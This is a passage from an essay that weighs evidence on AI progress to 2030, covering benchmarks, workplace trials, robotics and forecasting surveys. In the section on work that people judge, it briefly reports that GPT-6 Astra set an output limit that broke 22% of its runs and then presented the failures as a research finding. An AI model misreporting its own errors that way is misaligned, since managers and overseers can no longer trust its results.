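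Programming is a harder test for the normal-technology view, because the tools are good and programmers are keen to use them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Perhaps AI sped up only part of the work, as it may have done at Anthropic. If coding were 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30%, and even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. Some of the extra code may also have had little value.

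The wider economy has so far looked ordinary too. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

The strongest evidence against this view is how many people use AI and how much they pay for it. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people in the world, so its growth continued after people had tried it out of curiosity. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed its initial growth to 100 million users in two months as curiosity, pointing out that it took about another year to reach 200 million.

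Revenue is better evidence than user numbers, since customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and in September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together that would be about $135 billion a year, less than 0.5% of US GDP. If the total tripled every year, it would reach about $3.6 trillion by late 2029, too fast a rise to fit the view that AI's economic effects will be gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that growth will slow well before then, so revenue should be one of the earlier signs of whether they are right.

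*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) describes the adoption of generative AI as so ordinary that it is boring. That fairly describes much everyday use, but it is of little help in predicting what would happen if the systems became able to do whole jobs.

### Replies to the argument

People had to rearrange factories for electric motors, which could not do it themselves. A sufficiently capable AI worker might not need a company to reorganise first. Companies already give remote staff an email account, access to files and a manager, and an AI that could learn the job from there would fit into the same arrangements. It might even do the reorganising itself.

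Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements". Companies would still have to test the system in their own setting and decide who was responsible for its mistakes. This would take time, though less than rebuilding a factory, and a firm run mainly by AI from the start could avoid some of the delay. The reply works only if the AI can learn a job as a new employee does, which the systems of 2026 don't reliably do.

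A second reply is that the most consequential use of AI may not require it to spread beyond the companies that build it. An AI company can use its own model for research on the day it finishes training it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that within a year or two each leading company's effective workforce would grow in this way from thousands to hundreds of thousands. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace also supports this reply, since the speed-up took place inside one company.

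Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving a system's design cannot remove obstacles outside it. Some abilities may require data that only real use provides, in which case each advance would have to wait for people to deploy the previous one. *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of the essay, raises the opposing possibility that an AI that became superb at coding might gain general skills, such as planning, and then need little feedback to learn other work. It could then do much of its learning inside the company developing it. This is most plausible for work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming.

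Misuse can also happen before organisations adapt. Thompson accepts the argument about jobs but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because even developers can't foresee which abilities will emerge. Replying in May 2026 in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker can bypass slow organisational adoption. They base their safety argument on a separate claim, that society can strengthen its defences. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to change the economy slowly and still expect it to cause sudden harm before 2030.

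### What both sides accept

Replying to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander treated self-improving AI as the main point of disagreement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They thought he had mostly talked past them. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini later brought them together with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors for a more productive exchange. Asterisk published their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in 2025.

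Both sides of the debate agree that AI is a normal technology until it gets close to "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. Neither side would be very surprised if AI in late 2029 had beaten experts on most existing benchmarks but still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris.

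| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Authors of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI arise? | Through long interaction with the real world, which limits the pace | Through automated research at AI companies |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Little about whether AI can do the job | Some are important evidence about automated AI research |
| How long will people outperform AI? | In many jobs, for at least 50 years | Strong AGI is more likely than not within a decade |
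| How can people control very capable AI? | Alignment helps, but so do other controls | Other controls will probably fail, so alignment is essential |

Part of this common ground no longer holds. The joint statement predicted that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would not be able to discover new science on its own. OpenAI's mathematical results suggest that the second prediction was too cautious, if mathematics counts as science. Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was then 2030 and Lifland's was 2035, but both now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

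### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their framework, because it concerns what happens after a technology is invented. They call its core claim "almost tautological". This makes the general framework hard to test, but they have named conditions under which it would fail, including the arrival of strong AGI within a decade. They also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that they would then probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

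They have since given self-improvement more attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan argued that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He urged his audience to take that possibility seriously, but said that nothing a company achieves in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different, with people and AI achieving together what neither could alone.

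Their view of agents has also changed. In May, Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. Even so, they counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

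To detect larger changes, they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing agents, into an early-warning system that identifies when agents have become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. They expect such a result to be a much harder test of their claims about slow adoption, because the agents' limited abilities would no longer explain why a firm in that field used few of them.

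## Evidence on the disputed abilities: learning on the job, new problems and open-ended work

The warning system that Kapoor and Narayanan plan depends on knowing what agents can do. People with different views of 2030 disagree most about four abilities: learning from experience at work, solving unfamiliar problems, doing work that no program can check, and acting in the physical world. Researchers tested all four in 2026. Results on the first two changed so quickly that conclusions from the summer were out of date by autumn.

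### Learning on the job

A fair test of learning needs a task that models did not meet in training and that people get better at with practice. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which the player explores a wilderness and uses cards to overcome obstacles. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current procedure:

1. The model receives the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards. It plays the opening part of the game ten times. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.
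2. A playthrough has 21 objectives, and the model has to discover what they are.
3. The model can keep notes in files. When the record of play reaches a limit, usually 250,000 tokens, software compresses it into a summary, so details survive only if the model has written them down.
4. The first eight playthroughs are for practice, and the model's score is the better of the last two.
5. In a separate run, the same model plays only twice, without practice. The difference between the two scores shows how much it learned.

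When Epoch AI launched the test in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well on early playthroughs as on later ones, even in runs of 30, according to *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). The models never mastered the basic tactics. Hostile creatures and other hazards take cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and random play loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. The models also kept choosing similar decks, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest.

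Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more explicit guide later helped more. The models struggled both to write useful advice and to follow it, which fits Patel's complaint about notes.

By October the results had changed. Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI also reports that frontier models now do better on average than the median person, though it compared them with only 13 people, who played under similar conditions for up to 60 hours each.

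These gains depend partly on how the test is set up. When Epoch AI made the software compress the record earlier, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, about as much as most leading models gain from eight rounds of practice. Extending a run from 10 playthroughs to 18 had little effect, though people can need dozens to master the game. Generality Labs, a firm that Epoch AI hired to audit the first version, found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. It thought the set-up prevented models from showing all they could learn.

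July's results were good evidence that AI needs a new way of learning. October's give more support to the view that developers can extend language models instead of replacing them, because the models learned more without any change to their parameters between games. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models took better notes. But learning to complete a few more objectives in a board game is far less than a new employee learns in their first six months, and a test that leaves the parameters fixed can't measure the lasting learning that Karpathy wants.

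A forecast in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is closer to what an employer would care about. *AI predictions for 2027* predicts that by the report's 2027 edition, some agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers as it did at the start, with the underlying model unchanged. This condition excludes model upgrades, the usual way AI products improve. The agent could learn by any other method, including notes, retrieval of old records or small changes to the parameters (if those don't count as an upgrade).

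It would still need careful measurement. Suppose an agent fails 30 of its first 100 tasks and 15 of 100 a month later. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but the customer may have learned to write clearer requests, or may have stopped giving the agent jobs it was bad at. The developer might also have rewritten its instructions, in which case people did much of the learning. The best test would be to give the same new tasks to the experienced agent and to a fresh copy of the same model. If the experienced copy failed half as often across several kinds of job, Patel's main objection would be much weaker. Better scores on EBR-bench would matter much less if the two copies performed alike after a month.

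### New problems

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games on coloured grids, all of which people can solve. The player gets no instructions and has to try the controls to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and use that knowledge on later levels. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a model that wins by trying everything scores low.

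This is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, because it measures how efficiently a system learns a new skill. Leading models had nearly mastered the foundation's first set of puzzles by then, but their best initial score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which reported a score of 62.7% for Astra.

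The foundation also gave Astra 99.9% on the same day, which is the figure in OpenAI's launch announcement. The two scores come from different harnesses, meaning the software that shows a model the state of the game, carries out its moves and manages the text it can see. The foundation got the lower score with its Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and the higher one with a harness that lets a model use its developer's own features for managing context, in this case OpenAI's.

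Managing context matters in these games because a player has to remember what it has already tried. If the record of an early experiment is no longer in the model's context, the model may repeat the experiment, and every repeated action lowers the score. The gap of 37 points therefore suggests that many of Astra's losses on the Standard harness came from forgetting earlier parts of the game rather than from failing to understand it. Results on EBR-bench also depended on how context was managed, though less strongly.

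The harness made a large difference to Astra, but nobody has shown that it would lift a model like Opus 4.6 to anything near 99.9%. The Next Web's headline, "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model", therefore goes too far. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, though 99.9% is more relevant to a customer who buys the model together with OpenAI's software.

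Astra did something similar in Earthborne Rangers. Its scores jumped because it learned to exploit a card that avoids much of the game's difficulty. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its potential, and the best human player had relied on it too. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure general skill at the game, not whether a model finds "one weird trick". The trick is arguably the more interesting result as a sign that a model can find an unexpected solution in an unfamiliar setting.

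Models have improved just as fast at Slay the Spire, a popular strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This is weaker evidence about how models handle new problems, because people have written a great deal about how to play the game.

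The results are strong evidence that systems built around language models can work out rules they have never seen. They are less decisive on Chollet's own measure, which accounts for practice, because AI companies had six months between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's score. That was enough time to train on games of the same general type, though the scores don't show whether any company did.

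The most informative score on any such test is therefore the one from its first day, before developers can prepare for it. In March that score was half a percent. If a future test has an unfamiliar format but is easy for people, and models match them on its first day, that will be strong evidence against the claim that models depend on having practised something similar. Another start near zero, followed by another rapid climb, would support Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it. It would also give some support to people who expect steady progress, since developers would again have closed the gap in months.

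### Work that people judge

Epoch AI has repeatedly tried to hand its own staff's work to AI. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave agents some of his tasks, and they failed every one. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. In October Epoch AI tried again with six models and 11 tasks, including graphic design, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff graded each result by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand over the task.

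In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did well on coding and data analysis but worse on tasks that required judgement. When asked to run a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one.

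In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models. None reached the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

Astra's pilot experiment shows why meeting 65% of the criteria can be worth much less than doing 65% of the job. A manager who reads a confidently stated but false finding has to notice the error, trace it to the output limit and run the experiment again. All the outputs would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted them.

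The average can also hide how close a model is to acceptable work. As with the 20-step task, small gains on each part compound. A model that met each of ten independent criteria 65% of the time would meet all ten about 1% of the time, but at 95% it would meet them all about 60% of the time. In practice, though, criteria aren't independent or equally hard, and the last ones a model still fails may be the ones that need judgement.

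Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping the task is sensible for a test meant to find remaining weaknesses, but it leaves some of the progress out of the average score. The kinds of mistake matter more than the exact percentage, because the test has so few tasks and they all come from one organisation, whose work is unusually close to AI research.

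Tests in other professions have found similar problems. For BankerToolBench, around 500 current and former investment bankers helped to design or review tasks that take a junior banker five hours on average. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready for client delivery* reports that none of the AI outputs was good enough to send to a client. Bankers thought that 13% needed light edits, 19% moderate edits and 41% a major rework, and that 27% were unusable. More than half the bankers would still use the outputs as a starting point. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are now several releases old.

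AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, is closer to the messiness of real office work. Its 91 tasks require a model to piece together projects lasting several weeks from thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable documents. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by comparing several sources, and those mistakes are harder for a manager to catch.

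### Research on unpublished questions

Open-ended research is especially important because forecasts of a break before 2030 depend on AI doing it. It is hard to test because an agent can find published answers on the web or may have seen them in training, and few people can judge an answer to a question that nobody has solved.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by working with the researchers behind two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for running experiments. It had full control of a computer and access to the web. Its task was to write a paper that a top conference would accept. The original researchers then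 reviewed the result.

The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. The agents could build and run experiments for days, but the research as a whole fell short of what the experts expected.

Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, and NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. But unlike ordinary reviewers, they also knew which ideas had failed and which results would be surprising. A stronger study would mix the agents' papers with papers by people and hide who wrote which.

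Epoch AI's InnovationEval measures an agent's results instead of relying on a reviewer's judgement. The agent tries to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that it has never seen. The first version used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best agents achieved only 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. Its subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise".

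Agents did not do much better on InnovationEval, where the goal is a number, than they did with the rejected papers, which human reviewers judged. This is only one case, but it suggests that the papers failed partly because agents have trouble finding good ideas as well as presenting them, and not only because reviewers are hard to please. InnovationEval sets a hard standard, however, since most machine-learning researchers could not invent a specific recent advance on demand either.

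These results are some evidence against forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, although the models tested are already weeks or months behind the frontier. The results are compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, because agents that do the engineering can speed up researchers who supply the ideas. The State of AI Report includes a forecast, not yet resolved, that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat model research led by people, with equal time and compute. That outcome would be much more decisive, and repeating it on several unrelated projects would strengthen the case for automated research far more than any number of completed coding tasks.

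### Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over

Models plainly do better when they can check their own work. The table puts some of the best results side by side.

| Work | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath's hardest problems | The correct answer | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| MirrorCode: rebuilding real programs from scratch | The new program behaves like the original | 56% in July 2026 |
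| Remote Labor Index: freelance projects | A paying client would accept the result | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| AA-Briefcase: long office projects | The result meets every criterion | 3% (Fable 5) |

The percentages come from different models and tasks of different difficulty, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of checking. MirrorCode is the most striking entry because, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), some of its programs run to tens of thousands of lines and models work on them for weeks. An agent can repeatedly compare its program with the original and fix one difference at a time, but it has no comparable way to check whether a chart is too cluttered.

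METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares two ways of judging the same work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model attempted changes that people had already made to large open-source projects. Evaluators checked that the instructions were clear and needed no private knowledge, then ran each solution against the tests from the human version. The model succeeded much less often when people reviewed the whole result. Code can pass its tests and still lack documentation or be hard for others to maintain.

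Checkable tasks are also easier to divide up. A team of people who each knew little about the project could rebuild a program if tests showed what remained to be done, so the job may take months of labour without requiring anyone to understand it all. Planning a research project is harder to divide up. A model's success at rebuilding a very large program is therefore weak evidence that it could run an equally long project in which early decisions affect everything that follows.

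Even so, AI systems have improved at work that can't be checked automatically. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold between the benchmark's first results and Fable 5. The index uses a panel of 40 judges (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*), so models could not have achieved this gain just by learning to pass software tests.

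OpenAI's figures on its own research work point the same way. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's had on the shorter ones, so the length of task agents completed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, although we can't tell from the figures whether it matches the four-month doubling time in recent estimates. Naam reached a gloomier conclusion from the company's data by looking at 80% reliability, where progress was much slower. Both conclusions could be right if agents are succeeding at longer tasks but still make careless mistakes on short ones.

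By early 2026, models had a 50% time horizon of at least 12 hours on METR's tasks, but OpenAI's agents in October still failed slightly more than half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. Part of this gap may come from METR's timings, which are for people new to a project. The rest probably comes from how messy real research is.

Success also varied greatly between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. All three involve software, so sorting work into "checkable" and "open-ended" is too crude a way to predict which jobs agents can take over. How much an agent must know about the company's own systems may matter as much.

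Automatic tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives the example of an agent that fails because a website requires proof that its user is human. The article recommends long trials in real settings, with people reading the records afterwards to tell a lack of skill from an accidental obstacle. One of its examples is an agent project by Nicholas Carlini that produced a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) capable of compiling the core of the Linux operating system. Such trials need a lot of human attention, so their samples are small.

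This evidence favours the steady-trends view of where AI is heading and the ordinary-technology view of where it is now. Gains carry over to work that people judge, but late and unevenly, and a model that saves an employee time may still be far from replacing one. Epoch AI's test could show whether the delay is shrinking. If the newest models tested met all the criteria on most of the existing tasks by the end of 2027, and on fresh tasks from other organisations soon after, a capable office collaborator by 2030 would look very likely. If scores on checkable work kept rising while staff still rejected nearly all the models' other work, there would be good reason to think that the remaining problem needs more than better models of the current kind.

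### The physical world

Steinhardt gave a 40% chance that by 2030 an AI system would autonomously assemble a scale-replica car. The task is a good test of general ability because the system has to understand the instructions, find the right parts, handle small pieces precisely and notice when something doesn't fit. Factory robots have built real cars for decades, but engineers program each movement and design the robots' surroundings to suit them.

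General-purpose models have begun to control robots in factories. PYMNTS reported in November that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This result is a better sign of practical use than a laboratory demonstration, though sorting is much simpler than assembly.

A 96% success rate on each step is also less reliable than it sounds. If a kit needed 100 steps and the robot couldn't correct its mistakes, it would finish fewer than one kit in 50 at that rate. To finish half of them, it would need to succeed on 99.3% of steps. Trying again would help with a misplaced part, but not with one that has snapped or been glued in the wrong place.

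Anthropic's results bear more directly on whether a robot needs a new kind of AI. The company claims that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Its announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture under the model's control. On RoboDojo, a public benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat both the other frontier models run with the same software and most systems built specifically for robots.

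This is a problem for LeCun's expectation that physical skill will require a system that learns a model of the world mainly by prediction from video, because a general model with a language model at its core outperforms many specialised systems here. But Anthropic chose the demonstrations, and a simulator leaves out much of what makes handling objects hard, such as worn surfaces and parts that bend. A model can also plan well while relying on separate software to control the robot's fingers, so the result doesn't show that language models have acquired the fast physical judgement LeCun has in mind.

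Steinhardt's 40% still looks reasonable, and perhaps a little low, because one successful assembly after many failures could be enough to meet the forecast. A useful robot would have to succeed routinely. Independent evaluators could test this by buying several kits that the developers had never seen, giving each robot the parts and printed instructions, and counting every attempt, including those in which a person had to step in. If a general-purpose model built most of the kits unaided, it would be hard to maintain that physical work needs a completely different kind of AI. Success only by systems with a learned world model would give LeCun evidence he has so far lacked that physical work requires one.

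## What panels and scenarios expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

Governments have to plan for 2030 before tests of learning, research and robotics can settle which view is right. Two official bodies have responded with detailed scenarios of several possible futures, but have declined to say how likely each one is. Forecasting groups have asked hundreds of people for dates and probabilities. Some earlier forecasts have now come due, so their accuracy can be checked.

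### Official scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios. It draws on evidence up to October 2025 and interviews with nine technical experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

| Scenario | The best systems in mid-2030 | Software task they complete half the time | Historical parallel |
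|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do short, clearly defined tasks with a lot of human help, much as in 2025 | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, while people define the tasks and review important decisions | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer within limits that people set | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
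| Progress accelerates | Match or beat people at most or all cognitive abilities | Over a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

The task lengths extend METR's time horizons, starting from about two hours. In the first scenario, the horizon doubles once and then stops. In the second, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. In the third, the horizon keeps doubling about every seven months. In the fourth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

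The "days" in these scenarios are easy to misread as working days. Two hours, doubled every seven months for 57 months, comes to about 565 hours. That is 24 days of 24 hours each, but about 70 eight-hour working days, or more than three months of work. If the slower scenario's "2 days" are also 24 hours each, they equal six working days.

AI had already passed the lowest figure before the OECD published it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, which would still exceed four hours after METR's later correction of up to 20%. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes. AI may also exceed the slower scenario's forecast for 2030 well before then. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubled only every seven months, it would pass 48 hours in early 2027.

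Hobbs and colleagues also score each scenario on the OECD's nine scales of human ability. Even when progress accelerates, AI reaches the top level on only seven and remains one level short in physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

One variant of the third scenario, "Forgetful AI", is close to what Patel fears. Its systems are creative and good at judging their own reasoning, but they often fail when a task requires retaining something that was not in their training data. In the main version of continued progress, AI partly makes up for this with long context windows, databases of key facts and frequent automated retraining. The OECD therefore treats it as an open question whether AI will learn on the job, even at the same overall rate of progress.

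The interviewed experts mostly expected an outcome between the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. Some also thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people for decades. The OECD paper concludes that none of the scenarios can be ruled out, which doesn't help readers choose between them. It presents them only as a baseline for analysing what happens next.

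The British government has published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030, so readers can compare how expectations changed. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) came out of work in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team chose five uncertainties, such as capability and safety, and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office's second edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), appeared in June with new evidence and rewritten scenarios.

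| Capability in 2030 | Edition made in 2023 | Edition of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest case | Answers requests under close human oversight and struggles with tasks of many steps | Writes nearly all code and, in checkable fields, does tasks that take an experienced person days |
| Highest case | "Initial AGI", which acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and pursues goals over any length of time |
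| Superintelligence | A "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030 | No separate category, though the highest case comes close |

The lowest case changed most between the 2023 and 2026 editions. In 2023 it was called "AI Disappoints", and organisations used partly autonomous agents only where they had overcome practical obstacles. In the 2026 edition's lowest case, agents outperform experts at software engineering and cybersecurity. A policy based on the 2023 edition's lowest case would therefore have prepared for weaker systems than the 2026 edition's lowest case describes.

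The new lowest case already looks too low in one respect. In it, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof about three months later, so this slow scenario needs an exception, at least for mathematics.

The second edition also has a middle case, in which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and completes work that could take an experienced person a month or longer. Two scenarios with this level of capability have very different economies. In "Augmented Growth", about half of businesses adopt AI, people stay involved in most tasks, and wages rise for the majority. In "Transformation Economy", most businesses adopt AI, faster than any earlier technology. Displaced workers then spend less, much of the profit goes to AI companies abroad, and British growth falls. The difference between the scenarios fits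 Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system's abilities do not determine its effects, although the problem in "Transformation Economy" is rapid adoption.

Neither edition includes a response from the British government, because officials are supposed to use the scenarios to test possible responses. This makes the bad outcomes less informative as predictions, since a government facing mass unemployment would presumably respond.

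### How much of the disagreement comes from wording

Surveys give dates that are decades apart. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics). Its 2025 paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, covers the first three rounds, in which experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Most of their forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were claiming.

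AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed about 2,800 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at leading conferences or in journals. Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone. Its figures below date from late July 2026, and the institute's date from April and May.

| Question | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
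| Metaculus: "general AI" | One system passes a longer conversation test with images and sound, answers expert-level exam questions, solves programming problems and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts: tasks | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts: occupations | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panel members agree that AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

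The definitions differ in at least four ways. The institute excludes physical work, Metaculus requires one physical task for general AI, and AI Impacts requires all physical tasks. The standard of performance ranges from a pass mark on a few tests to the level of a top professional in every field. AI Impacts and the institute take cost into account, but Metaculus does not. A published test result can settle the Metaculus questions, whereas the institute's question requires a majority of experts to agree that AGI exists.

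80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition of general AI as both too hard and too easy to meet. The definition requires assembling a model car, and because robotics lags behind other abilities, a system might do remote office work well before it could do that. But the definition doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, and a system could meet it while being unable to do most remote jobs. Anyone who shares Steinhardt's 40% chance of a robot assembling a model car by 2030 can't consistently give general AI, so defined, more than a 40% chance by then, because the definition also requires passing other tests.

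Two comparisons help to separate the effect of a survey's wording from the effect of whom it asks. The first is within AI Impacts' survey, where researchers gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap comes from how the researchers reacted to the question. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and judges, while "task" makes them think of things a computer might do on its own.

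AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the task figures far more widely than the occupation figures, and proposes combining the two. The 2047 date is a task figure, and is the more exciting of the two results.

The second comparison uses the same wording with different people. In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years earlier than the researchers did. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and X posts, so it probably reached people who already expected fast progress. Its respondents also answered about a year later than the researchers, which could matter a good deal, since AI Impacts' median for tasks moved 13 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys.

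In these examples, rewording the question changed the answer about four times as much as asking a different group did, though the ratio would vary with the questions and groups. A 20-year gap between two published medians is therefore not enough to show that the forecasters disagree about AI.

Readers also mistake conditional dates for unconditional ones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most members would agree AGI exists before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047. A single forecaster with the experts' figures would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so that person's unconditional median would be later than 2050.

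The panel expects AI to have large effects even though it forecasts a late date for AGI. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% in the first round to 53% in the eighth. Among superforecasters, the most common answer moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

The institute has had its own trouble with wording. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported such answers as probabilities, and corrected the report after readers objected. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that more of the panel would choose another description. Even the slow description required considerable progress, so an expert who expected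 almost none had no suitable option.

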